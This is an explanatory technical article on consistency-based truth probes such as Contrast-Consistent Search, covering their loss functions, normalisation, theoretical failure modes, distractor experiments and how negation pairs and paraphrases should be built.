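# Choosing the transformations that a consistency-based truth probe should respect

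## What a consistency-based truth probe is

A consistency-based truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to sort statements into true and false. It is trained on rules that truth must follow, without labels saying which statements are true. For example, if "Paris is in France" is true, then "Paris is not in France" is false, and this rule can be applied without knowing which of the two is true. A probe whose scores break the rule cannot be tracking truth, so training searches for scores that follow it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), and most later work builds on it or criticizes it.

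### Activations, layers and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often a thousand or more, called the token's activation. Each layer revises the activations from the layer below, and the model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. Work on truth usually looks at the activation of a statement's final token, because a model that processes text from left to right has not processed the whole statement until that token.

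The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything to a human reader. A probe tests whether some property can still be recovered from them. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. Geometrically, the activation is a point in a space of many dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, and the sum measures how far along that direction the point lies. If a linear probe for truth works, the activations for true statements lie towards one end of the direction and those for false statements towards the other.

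Finding such a direction is routine when labels are available. *DePass* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the final token's activation at each layer, using prompts labeled as truthful or untruthful. Accuracy improved with depth and often passed 90% in the middle and later layers.

Human labels for training a probe can be wrong. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that imitates human text may pick up common misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for text that looks true may produce falsehoods its human raters cannot catch. A probe trained on those raters' judgements would learn their mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time. A method that has the model label its own data, without human labels or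 a probe, reached 80%, as high as the same model got with correct labels.

A second reason to do without labels, separate from rater fatigue, is that a model trained on human writing may represent what people believe as well as what is true. On questions where people are right, the two coincide, so a probe fitted to human labels could track either. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *CCS-Lib*, a software package for training such probes, therefore argue that telling the two apart sometimes requires avoiding human labels altogether.

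### How CCS works

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, two texts that give opposite answers. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) uses the pair "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." The first text in a pair is called x+ and the second x−. Exactly one of them is true, and no one has to label which. Any two answers that exclude each other can replace "Yes" and "No", such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

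The language model then processes both texts, and the experimenter records each text's activation at a chosen layer and token. Burns and colleagues used the last token and, for simplicity, mostly the last layer, though the middle layers gave better results for two of their models. The experimenter trains only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged.

The recorded activations differ for two main reasons. One text is true and the other false, which is the difference the probe should find. One text also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is far easier to find but useless for detecting truth. Normalisation is meant to remove this second difference by subtracting the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts.

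Suppose, as an invented example, that one number in the activation is 6 for "Are cats mammals? Yes", 0 for "Are cats mammals? No", 4 for "Are trout mammals? Yes" and 2 for "Are trout mammals? No". The "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average 1. Subtracting each average from its own group removes the large gap between "Yes" and "No", leaving +1 for both true texts ("Yes" for cats and "No" for trout) and −1 for both false ones.

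This works because the example has one question of each kind. If the answer to every question were "Yes", then every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the average would remove the information about truth along with the answer word. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such imbalance in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. As expected, probes trained only on correct solutions did markedly worse than probes trained on a balanced set. Probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well or better, which the same reasoning does not predict. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising.

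Next the probe gives each normalised activation h a score between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps a large positive sum to nearly 1, a large negative sum to nearly 0, and a sum of zero to exactly 0.5. The output p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text x is true.

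Training adjusts w and b to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs. The loss has two parts:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is small when at least one score is close to 0.

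| p(x+) and p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 1.13 |

Training should produce a pair like (0.9, 0.1), which rates "Yes" as very likely true and "No" as very likely false. The pair (0.5, 0.5) favors neither answer, but its consistency loss is zero because the scores add up to 1. The confidence loss is included to penalize such pairs. Both losses penalize (0.9, 0.8), which rates both answers as probably true. The confidence loss isn't enough by itself, because a probe could bring it to zero by scoring every text at 0. The consistency loss would then be 1.

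The confidence loss was originally meant to rule out the 0.5 solution, but it also does more. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one part of the loss at a time, using a slightly altered confidence loss and five datasets on which CCS does well. The full method's accuracy was between 87% and 100%. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. Blocking the 0.5 solution by other means did not restore the lost accuracy. They attribute this to the confidence loss pulling the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. A direction along which the activations barely vary will look consistent automatically, but it is uninformative.

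A good part of the success of CCS comes from the paired texts. If the two members of each pair differ mainly in truth, truth is one of the large differences left after normalisation, so a search for large differences will tend to find it. Fry and colleagues tried several loss functions and found that more than one reached high accuracy. They also concluded that the paired data drive the success of CCS more than the particular formula does.

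### From scores to answers

Once trained, the probe has two opinions on each question, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and they may differ a little because the loss only encourages agreement. CCS averages them:

p(question) = ½ [p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the average is 0.9. For 0.9 and 0.8 it is 0.55, so the probe still gives an answer, but a weak one. Fry and colleagues point out that the answer depends only on the difference between the two normalised activations. The average is above 0.5 exactly when w·(h+ − h−) is positive, so the constant b doesn't affect the answer.

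They also advise against reading the scores as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, they compared probes on the encoder and decoder of the same model. Read as probabilities, the encoder probe's scores looked much more confident, but it was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

CCS can separate two groups of statements without indicating which group is true. This is called the sign ambiguity. Suppose a probe gives every true text 0.9 and every false text 0.1. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant makes it give true texts 0.1 and false texts 0.9, but the loss is still 0.01 per pair. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups on the test set and kept the one with the higher accuracy, so no accuracy reported this way can fall below 50%. This method uses labels, but only to make one binary choice.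 They also sketch a way to make that choice without labels, by combining statements with "and" or "or".

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They balanced the datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. They trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

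CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average. The main baseline, calibrated zero-shot prompting, scored 67.2%. It picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that the two answers come up equally often. A supervised probe trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude T0, which was trained on nine of the ten datasets. On RoBERTa, CCS scored about two points lower than calibrated zero-shot prompting.

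CCS was striking because it could read answers off unlabelled activations at all, but its margin over random directions was modest. When Fry and colleagues later ran it on five datasets, CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy and untrained random directions averaged 63.9%, so 50% is too low a baseline for contrast pairs like these.

Transfer is better evidence that the probe had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it had not merely memorised the quirks of one task. It could still have picked up some feature other than truth that all these tasks share. Accuracy also varies widely between datasets. Schouten and Bloem tested the method on nine datasets with the more recent model Llama-2-7b, and accuracy ranged from 100% on simple comparisons to 54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On several datasets,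 the result depended heavily on the random starting point.

### Three kinds of truth constraint

CCS uses one transformation, swapping an answer for its opposite, which amounts to negation. Other transformations include rewording a statement, putting it in a different prompt template, adding a character's opinion, and replacing it with something that follows from it. Each transformation comes with a truth constraint, a condition that the scores must meet to behave as truth does. These constraints take three forms.

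Negating a statement flips its truth value, so if the probe scores "The Nile flows through Egypt" at 0.9, it should score "The Nile does not flow through Egypt" at 0.1.

**Truth stays the same.** The probe should give "The Nile flows through Egypt" and "Egypt is one of the countries the Nile runs through" the same score, because they mean the same thing. This constraint is called invariance. The research group EleutherAI, which worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, built it into the loss by penalising any spread in the scores within a paraphrase cluster, a set of differently worded statements with the same meaning. The group compared paraphrasing to image augmentation, which changes how a picture looks but not what it depicts.

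If one statement implies another, as "Anna lives in Paris" implies "Anna lives in France", the probe must score the second at least as high as the first. If the first scores 0.7, the second may score 0.7 or 0.95 but not 0.4. If the first scores 0.1, the second may score anything from 0.1 up, since Anna may well live in Lyon. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this test to the probabilities that language models give for future events.

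None of these constraints is specific to probing. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests language models directly on negation, implication, transitivity, and mutual exclusivity.

The step from "these scores behave like truth" to "these scores measure truth" is specific to probing. Burns and colleagues base it on the premise that truth satisfies consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Many features do fail to satisfy them. For example, negating a sentence reverses its truth value but does not change its topic. But Schouten and Bloem remark that one would expect the same basic consistency of any binary feature, and there are proofs that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss. How far the premise holds must therefore depend on which transformations the probe has to respect. In tests by Canavan and colleagues,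 none of the methods, including CCS, was reliable once some other feature stood out more strongly than truth. They name consistency properties richer than those CCS uses among the hopes they left untested.

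## What a transformation has to preserve and what it has to change

Adding transformations to a probe's training helps only if a probe that has learned something other than truth would violate the new constraints. A transformation must therefore meet three conditions. The experimenter must know how it affects a statement's truth value. It must change the non-truth features that the probe might learn, and those changes must not match the changes in truth value. The language model must still be able to evaluate the transformed statement.

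### Failing each part of the test

Swapping the country in a statement about a city fails because its effect on truth is unknown. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Italy" makes a true statement false, but changing "Paris is in Spain" to "Paris is in Italy" leaves a false statement false. Whether the truth value flips depends on whether the original was true, which is what the probe is meant to detect. Schouten and Bloem varied the country in one experiment, but their dataset marks which country is correct. Inserting "not" needs no such label, because it flips the truth value whether the original was true or false.

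Even when a transformation's effect on truth is known, it may also change some other feature. COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning, describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. Switching the answer flips the truth value, and often the sentiment too. After a host serves dinner, the options are that his guests went hungry or that they were gracious. After a man cuts in line, they are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The pleasant option is more likely in the first example, and the unpleasant one in the second. A probe that has learned sentiment can confidently give opposite scores to the two options in each question and still get only one question right. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction of contrast within the COPA pairs tracked sentiment. The next most consistent direction had 70% accuracy, while CCS usually did little better than guessing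 and reached 68% at best.

Negating a question can make a model more likely to answer it wrongly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compared several ways of asking whether a conclusion follows. Accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% for the affirmative forms but between 29.2% and 58.4% for the negated ones. Of the 29 models, 21 scored at least 10 points lower on "Does it not follow" than on the other negated forms. Part of that drop may come from English usage, since "Does it not follow that...?" often expects the answer "yes". The activations may also hold information that the models' answers don't reflect. But if a model evaluates the negated form wrongly, the consistency constraint penalizes the direction that represents its evaluation, and training may find another feature that satisfies the constraint better.

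Rewording a statement can also make a model less likely to evaluate it correctly. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some answers changed from wrong to right. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses more drastic rewrites, including typos and inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to the training data. A more drastic rewrite changes more features unrelated to truth, but the model is less likely to evaluate the result correctly.

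### What the negation pair lets through

Swapping "Yes" for "No" has a known effect on truth, and most models can handle it, but it leaves every feature of the question unchanged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss therefore cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-no feature of the question. Their result contradicts Burns and colleagues' premise that few features share truth's consistency.

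Theorem 1 starts from any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0. The rule might record whether the question mentions an animal, or which of two random words someone has added to it. Now define a probe by

p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two scores is always 0. The probe's answer to the question is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, which is the arbitrary feature.

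For example, take two favorable film reviews, and add "Shed" after the answer for one and "Banana" after the answer for the other. Let h be 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana".

| Text ends in | Is it true? | Truth probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1: "positive. Shed" | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Review 1: "negative. Shed" | No | 0 | 0 |
| Review 2: "positive. Banana" | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Review 2: "negative. Banana" | No | 0 | 1 |

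Both probes have zero loss on both reviews. The truth probe classifies both as positive, while the word probe classifies the second as negative because it contains the word "Banana". With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the answers, and each has a zero-loss probe. Only one assignment is correct, and one other reverses every correct answer.

Theorem 2 covers real probes, whose scores never reach exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any target feature, its proof constructs a new probe by replacing both scores with 1 minus themselves wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with the feature. For example, if the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85. Replacing the scores with 0.1 and 0.8 changes the answer to 0.15. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after, and so is the confidence loss, as long as it treats scores near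 0 and scores near 1 alike. The original confidence loss rewards only scores near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetric version. A probe's loss therefore cannot by itself identify the feature that the probe has learned.

### Why normalisation leaves the exclusive-or in place

The word probe computes the exclusive-or of two conditions, that the text ends in "Shed" and that the answer is "negative", so it outputs 1 when exactly one of them holds. A probe that only detected "Shed" would give both members of a pair the same score and have a high consistency loss.

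Normalisation removes the answer word but not this combination. To see why, suppose that one number in the activation represents the answer word, another the random word, and a third their exclusive-or, each taking the value 1 or −1.

| Text ends in | Answer word | Random word | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Shed" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "positive. Banana" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
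| "negative. Banana" | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean of "positive" texts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of "negative" texts | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the means turns every value in the answer-word column into 0 but leaves the values for the random word and the exclusive-or unchanged. The random word's values are equal within each pair, so they cannot produce opposite scores. Those of the exclusive-or are opposite, as the CCS loss requires.

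Truth is also an exclusive-or with the answer word. A text about a review is true when either the review is favorable or the answer is "negative", but not both. A normalisation that removed every such exclusive-or would remove truth too.

The theorems establish only that suitable scores exist. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't show that a given type of probe can produce those scores, or that training will find them. If the activations encoded only the answer word and the random word, the four kinds of text would sit at the corners of a square. The texts that should score 1 would be at opposite corners, and no straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two. A linear probe can learn the exclusive-or only if the model represents the exclusive-or along its own direction.

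### The banana/shed experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens. They gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews, each followed by a statement that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". In the modified version, they added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word in the "positive" and "negative" versions of each review. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 30 of 80 and trained CCS from 50 random starting points.

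The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well on the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the random words were added. Many CCS runs instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, although others did not. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's starting weights.

Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, also scored highly at telling which random word was present, "Banana" or "Shed", when applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair. PCA picks the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means groups nearby points. Neither uses a consistency loss, which suggests that a feature's prominence mattered more than the consistency rule.

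The effect varied with the model and the task. On a topic-classification task with Chinchilla, the correct choice stood out more than the random word, so PCA and k-means still did well. The random words had less effect on probes of T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, though some CCS runs still learned them. Few real datasets contain a feature as obvious as an added "Banana", but the experiment shows that the probes allowed by the theorems can be learned in practice.

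### The dispute over linear exclusive-ors

The researcher Sam Marks doubted some of these results when they appeared. In an online discussion, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a model with linear directions for two features will also have one for their exclusive-or, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to refute it. He reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

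Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities and their negations. He put "Alice:" before half the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, and trained supervised linear probes on the final token's activations. He then subtracted the mean activation from the negated and unnegated statements separately, much as CCS does with its answer words. A linear probe could no longer detect whether a statement was negated, but it could still detect the exclusive-or of negation and "Alice", meaning whether exactly one of the two was present.

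Shah's explanation was that a model with directions for two features and their exclusive-or can read off any yes-no function of the two. Chance seems less likely, because Marks repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that high-dimensional geometry alone did not account for the result. It is unclear how general the result is. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model got over 90% accuracy on the individual features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. An accuracy of 75% isn't good evidence that the exclusive-or has its own direction, since a probe that computes an ordinary "or" gives the right answer in three cases out of four.

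The exclusive-or was also less prominent than the features it combines. The negation and the name appeared along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. If this is typical, many of the false solutions allowed by the theorems will be too weak for CCS to select. CCS can still select a distractor that is prominent enough, as the banana/shed experiment shows.

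One remedy is to change the normalisation by grouping similar contrast pairs and subtracting the means within each group, as in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024). Among the "Shed" texts in the table above, the exclusive-or is 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Truth remains because the group contains both favorable and unfavorable reviews. In a version of the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised CCS's average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77, while a supervised probe reached 0.94. The method works only if the grouping picks up the distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues also tried it, but it didn't meaningfully change their conclusions about how hard the problem is.

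### Redrawing the random word

Another remedy is to change the data so that a probe that tracks the distracting feature violates a truth constraint. For example, we can pair the review that ends in "Shed" with a second version that ends in "Banana". The sentiment is the same, so the probe must give the same output for both. The word probe outputs 1 for the "Shed" version and 0 for the "Banana" version. If the penalty is the squared difference between the outputs, it is 1 for the word probe and 0 for the truth probe.

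If a coin toss decides the word for each version, two versions will have different words half the time, so the word probe's average penalty is 0.5. With five versions, the chance that all of them have the same word is 1 in 16. Both members of a contrast pair should get the same word, so that the word doesn't become another difference between them. Rewording the review while copying its original word doesn't penalize the word probe, because the probe still gives every version the same answer.

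*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests an "honesty direction", trained with labels, in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers. The direction failed when the wording changed. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 held-out questions reworded in three ways. (AUROC is the probability that an item from one class scores above an item from the other, so 0.5 is chance.) The direction may have depended on the wording, or the fine-tuning may not have carried over to reworded questions.

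Redrawing the word only partly avoids Theorem 1. Any feature that depends only on the question, not the version, still has a zero-loss probe, so ten unrelated questions still allow 1,024 assignments. Reducing that number requires constraints between questions. For example, an implication between two statements rules out one of their four possible combinations of answers.

### Which features survive which transformations

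The table below applies this reasoning to seven features. "Survives" means that a probe following the feature, alone or in an exclusive-or with the answer word, can still satisfy the constraint. Training may not find such a probe.

| Feature | Negation pair | Paraphrase | Template change | Opinion change | Logical relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | Survives: it flips with truth, so normalisation has to remove it | Survives: the answer stays the same | Survives, unless some templates reverse what "Yes" means | Survives: the answer stays the same | Survives implication; fails if two "Yes" answers exclude each other |
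| Polarity | Survives: it flips with truth, so normalisation has to remove it | Survives, unless "not open" becomes "closed" | Survives: the sentence stays the same | Survives: the sentence stays the same | Fails if affirmative statements imply negated ones and vice versa |
| Random word | Survives through the exclusive-or | Fails if redrawn; survives if copied | Fails if redrawn; survives if copied | Survives, unless redrawn | Fails if drawn separately for each statement |
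| Formatting | Survives through the exclusive-or | Fails if the rewording changes it | Fails if the templates vary it | Survives: the layout stays the same | Fails if it varies between linked statements |
| Stated opinion | Survives through the exclusive-or | Survives if the opinion stays | Survives if the opinion stays | Fails: the opinion changes but truth does not | Fails if the opinions contradict one another |
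| A character's coherent beliefs | Survives: belief in a statement rules out belief in its negation | Survives: the meaning stays the same | Survives if the character stays | Fails only if the new character believes something else | Survives: coherent beliefs obey logic |
| Truth | Survives: it flips | Survives: the meaning stays the same | Survives: the question stays the same | Survives: an opinion doesn't change the facts | Survives: truth obeys logic |

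Polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, needs particular care because it can combine with truth. For statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama-2 for the truth of the whole sentence, the truth of the sentence without its negation, and polarity. "Paris is not in France" is false as a whole, but true once "not" is removed. The two kinds of truth are the same for affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those could track either. The problem may shrink as models improve, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more consistent in more capable models.

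Some features that survive a transformation hurt a probe's accuracy more than others. Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to solutions of school mathematics problems. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. A character's stated agreement with a solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. This suggests varying the character's opinion before spending much effort on formatting.

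Some features are harder to vary because they are part of a statement's meaning. Rewording a political claim without changing its meaning will usually preserve its political leaning. Canavan and colleagues tested for political leaning using statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness, even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct. Rewording each statement would probably not have helped. A better approach is to link claims with different leanings through logical relations, so that a probe that tracks political leaning gives contradictory answers.

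A character's coherent beliefs are the hardest feature in the table to exclude. Farquhar and colleagues expect additional consistency properties to rule out distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed", but they suspect that simulated beliefs will remain a problem. A capable model may represent what many people believe, and coherent beliefs satisfy the same consistency rules as truths. Replacing the character with one who disagrees helps only if the probe was tracking that character's beliefs. If it tracks what most people believe, and the prompt names no one, none of the five transformations will reveal the error unless those beliefs contradict one another.

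## Building negation pairs

A CCS probe learns from pairs of texts with opposite truth values, so it can also learn any other difference between the two texts. Experimenters usually write the pairs by adding "Yes" and "No" to a question, adding two labels from the task, or inserting "not" into a statement.

| Construction | Example pair | What differs besides truth | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
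| "Yes" and "No" | "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No" | The last word | A probe trained only on affirmative questions may fail on negated ones |
| Task labels | "The sentiment of this review is positive" and "The sentiment of this review is negative" | The last word and its tone | Both labels may be wrong |
| Inserting "not" | "Paris is in France." and "Paris is not in France." | Polarity, length and sometimes the verb form | The model may misjudge the negated sentence |

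### What differs within each pair

If the two answers in a pair are "Yes" and "No", the texts differ only in the last word. A model that processes text from left to right therefore computes the same activations for everything before that word. The final activations differ only because of the answer word and how it fits the question. Normalisation removes the word's average effect.

Task labels have the same layout, but they also have their own meaning. "The sentiment of this review is negative" is true when the tone of the last word matches the tone of the review. A probe could learn to detect matching tone, which would give the right answers for reviews but be useless for questions like "Is 22+59=237?". Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this worry, since their probes transferred between datasets with different labels, for example from "Yes" and "No" to "positive" and "negative".

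Inserting "not" changes the middle of a sentence but keeps its last token, so the probe can't rely on a different ending. For example, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) turns the false statement "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" into the true statement "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'". The second statement is still longer, has a different verb form and contains a negation. Normalisation removes these differences only to the extent that they affect every sentence in the same way.

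### Opposites that can both be false

Logicians call two statements contradictories if exactly one must be true, as with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. "This review is positive" and "This review is negative" are contraries, because both are false if the review is neutral.

The CCS loss assumes contradictories. Burns and colleagues ask only for two mutually exclusive answers, and contraries meet that condition too. This does no harm if every review in the dataset is clearly positive or clearly negative. For a neutral review, however, an accurate probe should score both texts at 0, and the loss punishes it for doing so:

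| Scores for "positive" and "negative" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (accurate) | [0 − (1 − 0)]² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (undecided) | [0.5 − (1 − 0.5)]² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 (wrong about "positive") | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 | 0 |

The accurate scores have the highest loss of the three. If one review in ten is neutral, a perfect truth probe has an average loss of 0.1. A probe that labels every neutral review positive and classifies the rest correctly has a loss of zero, so training will favor it.

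The simplest fix is to ask about only one label, pairing "Is this review positive? Yes" with "Is this review positive? No". For a neutral review, the "No" text is now true. Removing the neutral reviews also works, but finding them requires labeling the data.

Inserting "not" doesn't guarantee a contradiction either. "Some birds can fly" and "Some birds cannot fly" are both true, so an accurate probe would score both at 1, and its consistency loss and confidence loss would each be 1. "All the guests did not leave" is ambiguous, since it can mean that everyone stayed or that only some did. Inserting "not" is safest in simple statements about a single subject. For statements with "all", "some" or "most", adding "It is not the case that..." to the front gives a true contradiction, though the unusual wording may make the sentence harder for the model to evaluate.

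### Claims with no right answer

Some claims have no correct answer, however carefully the pair is written. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as a form of the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. This principle probably does not hold for a claim about how society ought to treat gun ownership.

To test how such claims are scored, Canavan and colleagues mixed them with candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. The claims expressed typical liberal or conservative positions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and the political claims in between.

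To measure this, they calculated each method's relative confidence on the mathematics. Let G be the scores for the mathematics, P the scores for the political claims, and X an equal mixture of the two. Then:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²

Suppose half the solutions score 0.9 and half score 0.1, so Var(G) is 0.16. If every political claim scores 0.5, Var(X) is 0.08 and the relative confidence is 0.08/0.08, or 100%. If the political claims are also split between 0.9 and 0.1, Var(X) is 0.16 and the relative confidence is 0.08/0.16, or 50%. A value of 50% therefore means the method is as confident about politics as about arithmetic.

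On Llama 3.1 70B, every unsupervised method had a relative confidence below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The same was true of easy-to-hard methods, which use labels from an easier task. A supervised probe did well when it was trained with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, so the activations contained enough information to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

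CCS failed differently, by separating the items by source dataset. Whether an item is about mathematics is a yes-no feature of the question, so a probe can track it with zero loss, as Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem implies. CCS's low relative confidence therefore reflects both the gap between the two means and overconfidence about politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the datasets led some methods to separate them.

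The confidence loss may contribute to overconfidence, because it adds a penalty of 0.25 for an undecided pair. But it can't be the whole explanation, because methods that only prompt the model were also overconfident, as were probes trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. A score near 1 is no evidence that a question has an answer, so it is better to remove questions of value before training than to rely on the probe to score them near 0.5.

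### How polarity can invert a probe

A set of perfect contradictions can still produce a probe that fails on new sentences. Several research groups had found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and Bürger and colleagues set out to explain why. They used labelled statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, together with their negations. They then modelled the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B as

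activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones, where it points towards the false statements.

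| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| "Paris is in Italy." | −1 | 1 | −t_G − t_P |
| "Paris is not in Italy." | 1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| "Paris is not in France." | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The t_P column of this model has the same sign for both statements about France, so t_P tracks whether a statement would be true without its "not". When Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed, whereas guessing would give about 0.5.

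Among affirmative statements, t_G and t_P always change together, and a probe has no reason to separate them. Suppose that it learns their sum, t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the activations of true and false statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Measured along the probe's direction, this difference is

2(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the direction t_G is longer than the direction t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If they are equally long, the probe doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks the false ones higher.

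All three cases seem to occur within a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. The shares of truth-related variance along the two directions changed in step:

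| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| Middle layers | Falling | Larger than the polarity-dependent share |

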